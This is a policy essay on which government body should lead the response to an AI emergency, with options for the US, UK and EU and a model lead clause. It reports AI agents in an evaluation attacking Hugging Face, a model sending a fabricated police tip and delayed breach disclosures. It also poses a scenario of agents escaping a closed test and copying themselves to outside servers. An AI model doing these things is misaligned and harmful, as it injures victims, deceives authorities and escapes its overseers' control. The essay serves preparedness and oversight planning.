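As of December 2026, the US government does not appear to have named a lead agency for an AI emergency, meaning a sudden event that results from an AI system's capabilities or actions and needs a government response within hours to weeks. In 2020 the pandemic plans at least pointed to HHS as the lead. For an AI emergency, the department with the stronger claim to lead would differ depending on whether the emergency began in a bank's computers or in a biology laboratory.

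### The cyber directive of 2016

The nearest thing to a plan for an AI emergency is PPD-41, which divides the lead on serious cyber incidents among three agencies. The FBI leads on investigating the attacker, DHS on helping the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on intelligence. DHS does its part mainly through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and works with the companies that run critical infrastructure such as power grids.

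Whether PPD-41 is still in force is uncertain. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on the security of military and intelligence systems. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* lists two older directives that the memorandum cancelled, and PPD-41 is not one of them. This is only weak evidence that PPD-41 survives, because the memorandum covers only some government systems and a president can replace a directive without publishing the change. The White House is also still reorganizing its cyber staff. On 25 November it announced that its policy and operations teams would move under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*.

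Two agencies can give orders about cybersecurity. Under the June memorandum, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can issue emergency directives to agencies that run military and intelligence systems. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and ExecutiveGov reports that in June it ordered them to prioritise software fixes according to risk. HHS had no comparable power over other departments in 2020. But these directives apply only to the government's own computers, so neither agency could use them to switch off a system in an AI company's data centre.

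PPD-41 would also cover only some AI emergencies. If somebody used an AI system to design a pathogen, there might be no cyber incident, and HHS would lead the health response under its usual legal authority. If an AI system attacked a company's network without anyone telling it to, the directive would apply, but the quickest way to stop the attack might be for the system's developer to shut the system down. The FBI would probably depend on the developer to identify every copy and confirm that it had stopped.

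### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. Its three other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

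None of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force runs an agency that normally responds to emergencies. The wider membership is more powerful and includes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The group's first job is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and what the federal government should do about them. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and other failures, and recommend ways to improve the government's response. According to the Hindustan Times, the group's charter raises the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of such breaches.

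Trump told the group to coordinate federal work on AI, which is different from taking charge in an emergency. It might still take charge, because it has direct access to the president, as the coronavirus task force had under Pence. But the Super Intelligence Force may not last long. Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, an Italian news article, says without giving a source that Wiles will decide after the 120 days whether to extend the group or pass its work to another body. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that Congress had not authorised the group. Authorisation would help it last, though it did not keep the White House pandemic office staffed.

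The group met on 12 November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The members also discussed how to get critical infrastructure companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. This is useful preparation, but the published account does not mention who would receive a company's report.

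Responsibility for AI inside the White House had already shifted several times that year. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described several officials involved in AI policy, including Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July Cairncross announced a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about software vulnerabilities. Cairncross had lost his job by late November. Trump said he "didn't think that person was good enough", according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026).

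Clayton was acting cyber director while Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaited Senate confirmation. At the same time, he headed the intelligence agencies and chaired the Super Intelligence Force. Having one person in all three jobs can prevent some arguments about who is in charge. But under PPD-41 his intelligence office leads only on intelligence support, and nobody has explained which job would take priority in an emergency.

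The Justice Department set up its own task force in October and announced it on 5 November. The task force organises the department's AI investigations, includes the FBI and serves as the department's point of contact with Clayton's group. The memorandum that created it, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, focuses on foreign states, criminals and companies that misuse AI. An AI system that acts without instructions fits this focus less well, because there may be no one who intended the crime.

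### When the AI system is the source

NIST, the federal standards institute, has worked on that problem with NSA and CISA, and on 16 October they published ten practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break the limits its operator has set or weaken human oversight.

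The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's network. A control incident can also involve no hacking, such as when an agent makes unauthorised payments or operates machinery it was not supposed to touch.

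The definition excludes actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking, because the agencies count those as instructed. This makes sense for a company investigating why its controls failed, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which agency leads. The victim suffers the same damage either way, and investigators may need days to learn whether anyone instructed the agent. HHS's agencies had similar trouble classifying the flights from Wuhan.

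The practices are voluntary. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and ask companies to do such things as:

- limit what each agent can reach, and build ways to shut it down quickly;
- score incidents by severity and hold drills;
- keep the evidence, and check that containment works before restarting;
- tell anyone whose systems the agent compromised.

Companies would report to several government agencies. According to National Law Review's summary of the ten practices, companies should first meet any legal duties to report to CISA and law enforcement. They can then volunteer details of control incidents and near misses to specialist AI centres at NIST and NSA. This could work if the agencies quickly passed reports to one another, but none of the practices puts a government body in charge of acting on the reports.

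NIST describes this work as unfinished. The administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in Raunak and Cihon's slides for a NIST workshop in May, *AI Incident Management* (2026), asks the government to build AI into existing incident response doctrine and gives NIST the lead in adding AI to the relevant standards and frameworks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying responsibilities among the developers, deployers and users of AI systems as a remaining task. Somebody else would still need to settle responsibilities among government agencies.

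### Two incidents in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was an early test of who would act in an AI emergency. OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the company between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*).

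For four days, the public knew about the attack but OpenAI had not yet traced it to its own agents. It appeared to be an ordinary cyber incident with an unknown attacker. Under a plan that assigned control incidents to a special lead agency, nobody would have had reason to call that agency until 20 July at the earliest.

The companies did most of the visible work. Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI identified its agents and moved to contain them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). It is unclear when OpenAI first told a federal agency, or whether the FBI and CISA took on the roles that PPD-41 would give them. The two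 agencies may have done so privately, as investigators often do.

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is a clearer case of a government learning late. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. In the US, 84 days after the first COVID-19 case was 13 April 2020, a month after Trump had declared a national emergency. Unless Services Australia had noticed the breach itself, a lead agency named in advance would have had nothing to respond to during those twelve weeks.

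The *TechRadar* article is an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, who has a commercial interest in the subject. But its other examples also involve long delays. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach involving its Gemini model. CNA also reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

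A company may disclose an incident late because it discovered it late. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would therefore do little for the police in Philadelphia, who would benefit more from better monitoring. A deadline would matter most where a company knew about an incident and kept quiet, but the published dates do not show how often that happened.

### CISA's place

CISA has the strongest claim to the job of helping victims of an AI-driven cyberattack, but none of the Super Intelligence Force's four leaders comes from the agency. Geller (2026) pointed this out the day after the announcement, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later, in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, he reported that experts worried the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

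The agency still has some role. It helped write the October practices, and the task force is supposed to work with DHS, its parent department. ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* reports that the agency's own strategy, also issued in October, has "leading national cyber defense" as one of its three pillars. Other departments may not accept that claim to lead.

Staffing is a more immediate problem. According to figures cited at a congressional hearing on 19 November, CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. A few days later, the White House said the agency had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more. If the hearing's figure already included those 200 hires, CISA would still be almost 600 short after the new hiring, even if nobody else left.

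Several proposals would give CISA a more formal role. In an August report, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for AI to become the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as lead agency for its cybersecurity. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that one of the report's two authors argued that CISA already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicted that any attempt to name a formal federal lead for AI security would start a turf war.

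In November, House Republicans introduced four bills, two of which bear on who leads:

- The SECURE IT Act would write into law DHS's existing responsibility for the information technology sector, which it would carry out through CISA.
- The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board within CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have no power to regulate.

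The other two would have CISA help civilian agencies keep track of the AI agents on their networks, and let it recruit AI specialists.

These proposals are mostly about protecting systems from attack or learning from an attack afterwards. A sector lead would help OpenAI if a foreign government tried to steal its models. The lead's role would be less clear if OpenAI's agents were the attackers, since CISA would then have to protect other companies from one it was meant to support. None of the proposals puts CISA in charge of the whole federal response to an AI emergency.

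| Job | Who has the best claim in the US | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding policy | The president, with advice from the Super Intelligence Force | Whether the group will continue after its report |
| Coordinating departments | The Super Intelligence Force, or the National Security Council | Which of the two would do it in an emergency |
| Running operations | The FBI and CISA for cyber incidents, HHS for health | Who would deal with the AI developer, and who leads if the harm is neither cyber nor medical |
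| Speaking to the public | No named official | Who would speak for the government |

### The UK and the European Union

Under the British lead department model, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would probably lead, because it is responsible for AI policy and houses the AI Security Institute, the government's team for testing advanced models. But it is unclear whether any official document makes it the lead department for an AI emergency. Another department could lead depending on what the AI system had disrupted. For example, the health department could lead if hospitals stopped working. In a catastrophe, the prime minister could move the lead to the Cabinet Office.

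The European Union has a clearer place to send reports. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for failing to comply. This gives the Commission more direct authority over AI developers than CISA has.

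The AI Office is a regulator, though. The police, hospitals and civil protection services that would deal with the damage belong to the member states. If a crisis needed a joint political response, the country holding the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU could bring governments together through the EU's general crisis arrangements. The AI Act does not name a body to lead that wider response.

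## Choosing a lead agency for an AI emergency

In the US and the UK, the health ministries that plans had named to lead in a pandemic lost the role largely because they lacked things the plans had not given them. Those gaps make a good first test for any body that might lead in an AI emergency:

- Power to direct other bodies. HHS and DHSC had the title of lead without this power, while Taiwan's commander could give orders to ministries and local governments as soon as the command centre opened.
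- Money on the first day. HHS declared a public health emergency with an empty emergency fund, and FEMA's fund opened only six weeks later.
- A working operations centre. FEMA had one, so states finally had a single place to send requests. Northern Ireland had to open and staff its hub in the middle of the emergency.
- Technical knowledge. FEMA had to borrow its experts from HHS and other agencies, and for weeks nobody knew how they fitted into its centre.
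- Direct access to the head of government. Azar chaired the coronavirus task force but could not command other cabinet secretaries. Access is no guarantee of success, though, since Test and Trace and the Vaccine Taskforce both had it.
- A written handover. After FEMA took over, some staff in its own centre still thought HHS was in the lead.

Legal authority over other departments is harder to improvise than money or expertise, so it should count for more when choosing a lead agency. A written handover takes almost no effort to prepare, so there was little excuse for not having one in March 2020.

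### What AI adds to the list

The lead in an AI emergency would also need access to the companies that hold the systems. Any competent laboratory can study a virus, but an AI developer usually keeps control of its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), its logs and the means of switching it off. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, considers using section 705 of the Defense Production Act to compel companies to share information. The section, part of a Korean War law, lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, but not switch off a system. Biden used it in a 2023 order requiring regular reports from AI developers, which Trump cancelled in January 2025. CNAS notes that authority for most of the act lapsed that September and that Congress had not renewed it by November 2025.

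Clearance for secret information matters because one of the first questions will be whether a foreign state is responsible. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four exercises by RAND, an American research organisation, in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack through vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it. If China was behind it, the players wanted to deter China from acting around Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was behind it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could not do both, and they learned only in the second half of the exercise, a week later in the story, that AI agents were responsible. (About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts rather than current or former officials, so the exercises say more about the problem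 than about how a real White House would behave.)

Secrecy can also keep a plan from the people who have to use it. According to Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, the planners of the War Book of 1939, Britain's plan for going to war, assumed that public servants who had never seen it could simply activate it. At least the name of the lead agency should be public. The British government already publishes a list of lead departments, the Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), last updated on 26 November 2026.

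Finally, the lead should have no duty to promote the AI industry. In the pandemic, Hancock chaired the group that was meant to check his own department, but that is only a loose parallel. Nuclear power offers a closer one. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted reactors and regulated their safety. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business, and the name of NIST's AI centre includes "Advancing Innovation". Its staff could explain how a model works, but it would be awkward for them to order a company to suspend its main product.

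### What others have proposed

Most writing on AI emergencies covers what to do, and much less covers who should be in charge. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, complains that "reporting is not response". It says that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

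CNAS comes closest to naming a lead. It wants NIST's AI centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to be the "interagency lead for AI risks". It also wants a working group on AI and national security under two White House bodies, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. The group would be modelled on the Cyber Response Group, which meets during and between crises and can set up a team to run the response, as it did after the SolarWinds breach of 2020. But CNAS proposes the lead title as part of keeping the government informed about AI, and doesn't name a lead in any of its recommendations on incident response. An official reading them in an emergency could make a case for any of the three bodies.

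The centre would also have trouble hiring. According to CNAS, the best-paid AI evaluation job in NIST's 2025 budget request had a salary of $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for similar work. A technical agency that cannot recruit will depend on the developers' engineers to explain what their system has done.

A lead agency also needs to know when to start. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Their main recommendations divide the work among developers, government departments and AI safety institutes, and name no lead. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a possible threshold. It separates minor "deviations"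 from more serious events by the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national. This threshold is objective, but officials usually add up losses after the event, so it would be slow to trigger a response.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system deliberately works against human control. For accidents, such as trading agents that trigger one another, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock markets. For deliberate cases, he recommends that officials authorise increasingly harsh steps, from isolating part of a network to shutting down power supplies, and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

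Although his subject is containment, the distinction affects the choice of lead. A technical agency has to design and test circuit-breakers long beforehand, while cutting off a region's electricity needs the president's authority. But officials have to know which kind of event they are facing, and RAND's players did not.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concentrates on legal powers. Its 2025 report, summarised by Gevao in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, found that the UK government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. The think tank called for a law that would let ministers obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. The report drew on the UK's biological security strategy and on COVID-19.

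Governments have got as far as listing the risk. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The UK's National Risk Register treats AI as a "chronic" risk, though the science and technology department's own register includes loss of control, according to a minister's answer of February 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The "chronic" label doesn't suit an event that needs decisions within hours.

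*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they have an emergency plan that covers AI and "explicit inter-agency emergency coordination arrangements". Both criteria are reasonable, but the American pandemic plans of 2017 and 2018 would have met the equivalent criteria for pandemics.

### Four designs

Suppose the United States chose among four ways of assigning the lead:

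- One technical agency. NIST's AI centre leads from start to finish.
- The centre of government with a technical deputy. A White House official leads, and the head of NIST's AI centre is the deputy.
- A split by function. The FBI investigates, CISA helps the victims, and NIST's AI centre deals with the developer. This extends the existing cyber directive.
- A staged lead. CISA leads at first, with NIST's help, and a White House official takes over when the event meets set triggers. South Korea's alert levels work in a similar way.

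Suppose an American developer calls the government on a Saturday morning. Its AI agents, which were supposed to stay inside a closed test, have broken into outside systems in five countries, including a payments company's systems and a hospital group's booking system. By hour 6 the developer has stopped every agent it can find. It doesn't know whether any of them copied themselves elsewhere, or whether an outsider was giving them instructions.

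By day 3, investigators have found copies of the model on rented servers in two countries. Two allied governments want to inspect the model. The developer has suspended it for all customers, including hospitals, and wants to switch it back on.

By day 30, nobody has seen a new copy for two weeks. The developer wants to resume training, and a second company has just reported something similar.

| Design | Hour 6 | Day 3 | Day 30 |
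|---|---|---|---|
| One technical agency | Asks for the right logs, but can only request a suspension | Cannot settle a dispute between departments, so the White House steps in without a handover | Can judge whether the developer's new controls work |
| Centre with a technical deputy | Spends time learning what happened, but can call any department or foreign government | Decides when the model comes back and who does what | Has other crises to deal with, so the deputy does most of the work |
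| Split by function | Three agencies call the developer separately | Each agency protects its own task, and nobody can overrule it | Each agency finishes its part, but nobody declares the emergency over |
| Staged lead | CISA gathers the facts with NIST's help and warns the White House | The White House decides, after a written handover | The White House hands back to CISA |

Technical knowledge matters most at hour 6. Someone has to ask the developer whether it has checked similar agents for the same behaviour, and whether it has had another company's model review the logs, in case its own model misreports them. NIST, NSA and CISA recommended both checks in October, according to the National Law Review. A White House official without technical staff would probably not think of either.

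By day 3 the disputes are between agencies. The FBI might want the rented servers left running so it can see who controls them, while CISA wants them off. The Commerce Department might back the developer's request to restart. A split lead cannot resolve these disputes, because under the cyber directive each agency keeps control of its own people. Coordination abroad is a little easier than it looks, because international organisations can activate crisis protocols without waiting for states to agree, as the British think tank Chatham House points out. It suggests, for example, that the Financial Stability Board could extend its arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, which would help with the payments company under any of the four designs.

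On day 30 the main question is technical again. The October practices suggest replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. The White House has no particular advantage in this work, and it may not be able to stay involved. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life. If an incident like this happened every month and took 30 days to close, the White House would be leading an AI emergency all year.

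The staged lead is the best option because it puts technical people in charge at the start and the end and uses the president's authority in the middle. It also has the most ways to fail, since it needs two handovers and depends on somebody admitting that the trigger has been met. If the trigger is discretionary, leaders who underestimate a threat can wait, as the UK's did in early 2020. The move to the White House should therefore happen automatically unless the president stops it. If a government will not accept that, a lead at the centre with a technical deputy is safer, because it needs no handover in the first days.

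### A model lead clause

An American version of the staged lead might read as follows. The times and sums are only illustrations.

1. *Start.* When a developer reports, or a federal agency finds, that an AI system has taken significant unauthorised action on other people's systems, the Director of CISA leads the federal response. This applies whoever or whatever caused the action.
2. *Move to the White House.* Twelve hours later the lead passes to the AI Emergency Coordinator, a full-time official whom the President has named in advance, if the action has affected more than one country, if it has interrupted an essential service, or if the developer cannot show that it has stopped every copy. The President may prevent this transfer, or bring it forward, in writing.
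3. *Deputy.* The head of NIST's AI centre is the technical deputy and attends every meeting at which the lead makes decisions.
4. *Powers.* The lead may assign tasks to federal departments. The lead may also order a developer to keep and hand over records, admit investigators or suspend a system. To suspend a system against the developer's wishes, the lead needs a written finding from the technical deputy. The suspension ends after 72 hours unless a federal judge extends it.
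5. *Money.* The lead may spend up to $200 million from a standing fund, with or without a Stafford Act declaration.
6. *Public information.* The lead speaks for the federal government or names one person to do so.
7. *Handover.* The outgoing lead lists the orders in force, the decisions still open and the person responsible for each task. Both leads sign the list and send it within an hour to every agency, state and company involved.
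8. *End.* The Coordinator's lead returns to CISA after 30 days. The President may renew it twice, giving Congress the reasons each time. After that, only Congress may extend it.
9. *Successors.* If a reorganisation abolishes an office named here, the body that takes over its staff takes over its duties.

CISA goes first because its normal work includes helping the victims of cyberattacks, so it could already be involved before anyone knew that an AI system was the source. In July 2026, nine days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's finding that its own agents were probably responsible. CISA would need more staff than it has now. The first paragraph also covers agents that an outsider has tricked, which the October definition of a control incident leaves out.

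The sixth paragraph answers the question of who would speak to the public "when false messages flood their feeds", which comes from the online forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*. People can more easily check whether an announcement is genuine if they already know who is supposed to make it.

The ninth is included because governments reorganise often. According to RUSI's *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, Andy Burnham announced in his first week as British prime minister that he would abolish the science and technology department, which had the best claim to lead on AI in the UK.

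A president could put much of this into a directive. The fund, the power to suspend a private company's system and the judge's role would need an act of Congress.

### Objections

An AI emergency may move too fast for any handover. Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, and twelve hours would then be far too long. The best response is to make the most urgent decisions in advance. Circuit-breakers can work without anyone's permission on the day, and the lead can approve other measures beforehand. RAND's players listed several that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. The incidents of 2026 also suggest that detection can take far longer than a handover, since Australia heard about the breach of its Medicare portal after 84 days. Still, no choice of lead agency would help much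 in an event that does most of its damage in the first few hours.

A president or prime minister will also probably take over regardless of the plan, as Trump and Johnson did, and nothing in the clause would stop them. But a president who takes over policy still needs someone to run operations, and everyone else still needs to know who that is. South Korea's plan expected the prime minister to step in, and it kept the disease agency at work underneath him. The likelihood of a takeover is therefore mainly an objection to plans that only name an agency. A clause can do little, however, to stop a president from handing work to trusted outsiders, as happened with Kushner's volunteers.

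The COVID-19 response may be a poor guide to choosing a lead agency for an AI emergency. A hostile AI system might read the response plan and adapt to it, which a virus cannot do. Most of the best experts on an AI system work for the company that built it, whereas health agencies employed many of the best experts on COVID-19. An AI emergency might also develop faster than a pandemic, which builds up over weeks, and responders might be able to end it by switching the system off. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early paper on the US government's readiness, sensibly draws on counter-terrorism and cybersecurity as well as pandemics.

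But most of the criteria come from how departments treat one another, which does not depend on the threat. The Treasury, for example, is no more likely to take orders from CISA than from HHS. The lessons about authority, money and handovers should therefore carry over. The objection does hold for the lessons about timing and where to find expertise, which carry over badly. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from a few countries in one pandemic, and nobody has shown that a lead agency meeting all six of the original criteria would have saved more lives.

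The last objection is that a strong lead agency may misuse its powers. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, is about state governors, but its argument applies to presidents too. Many state emergency laws were written when the main concerns were floods and enemy attacks, and they let a governor suspend regulations and take private property. Cato wants emergency powers to have an objective trigger and limits on scope and duration. It also says that a company's internal warning should not be enough to trigger them without independent scrutiny.

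That last condition is a problem at hour 6, when the company's report may be all the government has. As a compromise, the model clause lets the report start the response but requires a technical finding, and then a judge, for a forced suspension. This protection is weaker than it sounds because the technical deputy works for the president, judges tend to defer to the government in an emergency, and a company could lose many of its customers in three days offline. A president with a grudge could do serious harm within the rules, so this objection stands as well. Leaving the powers out would not remove the danger, because a president could still improvise them in an emergency, with no 72-hour limit for a judge to enforce.
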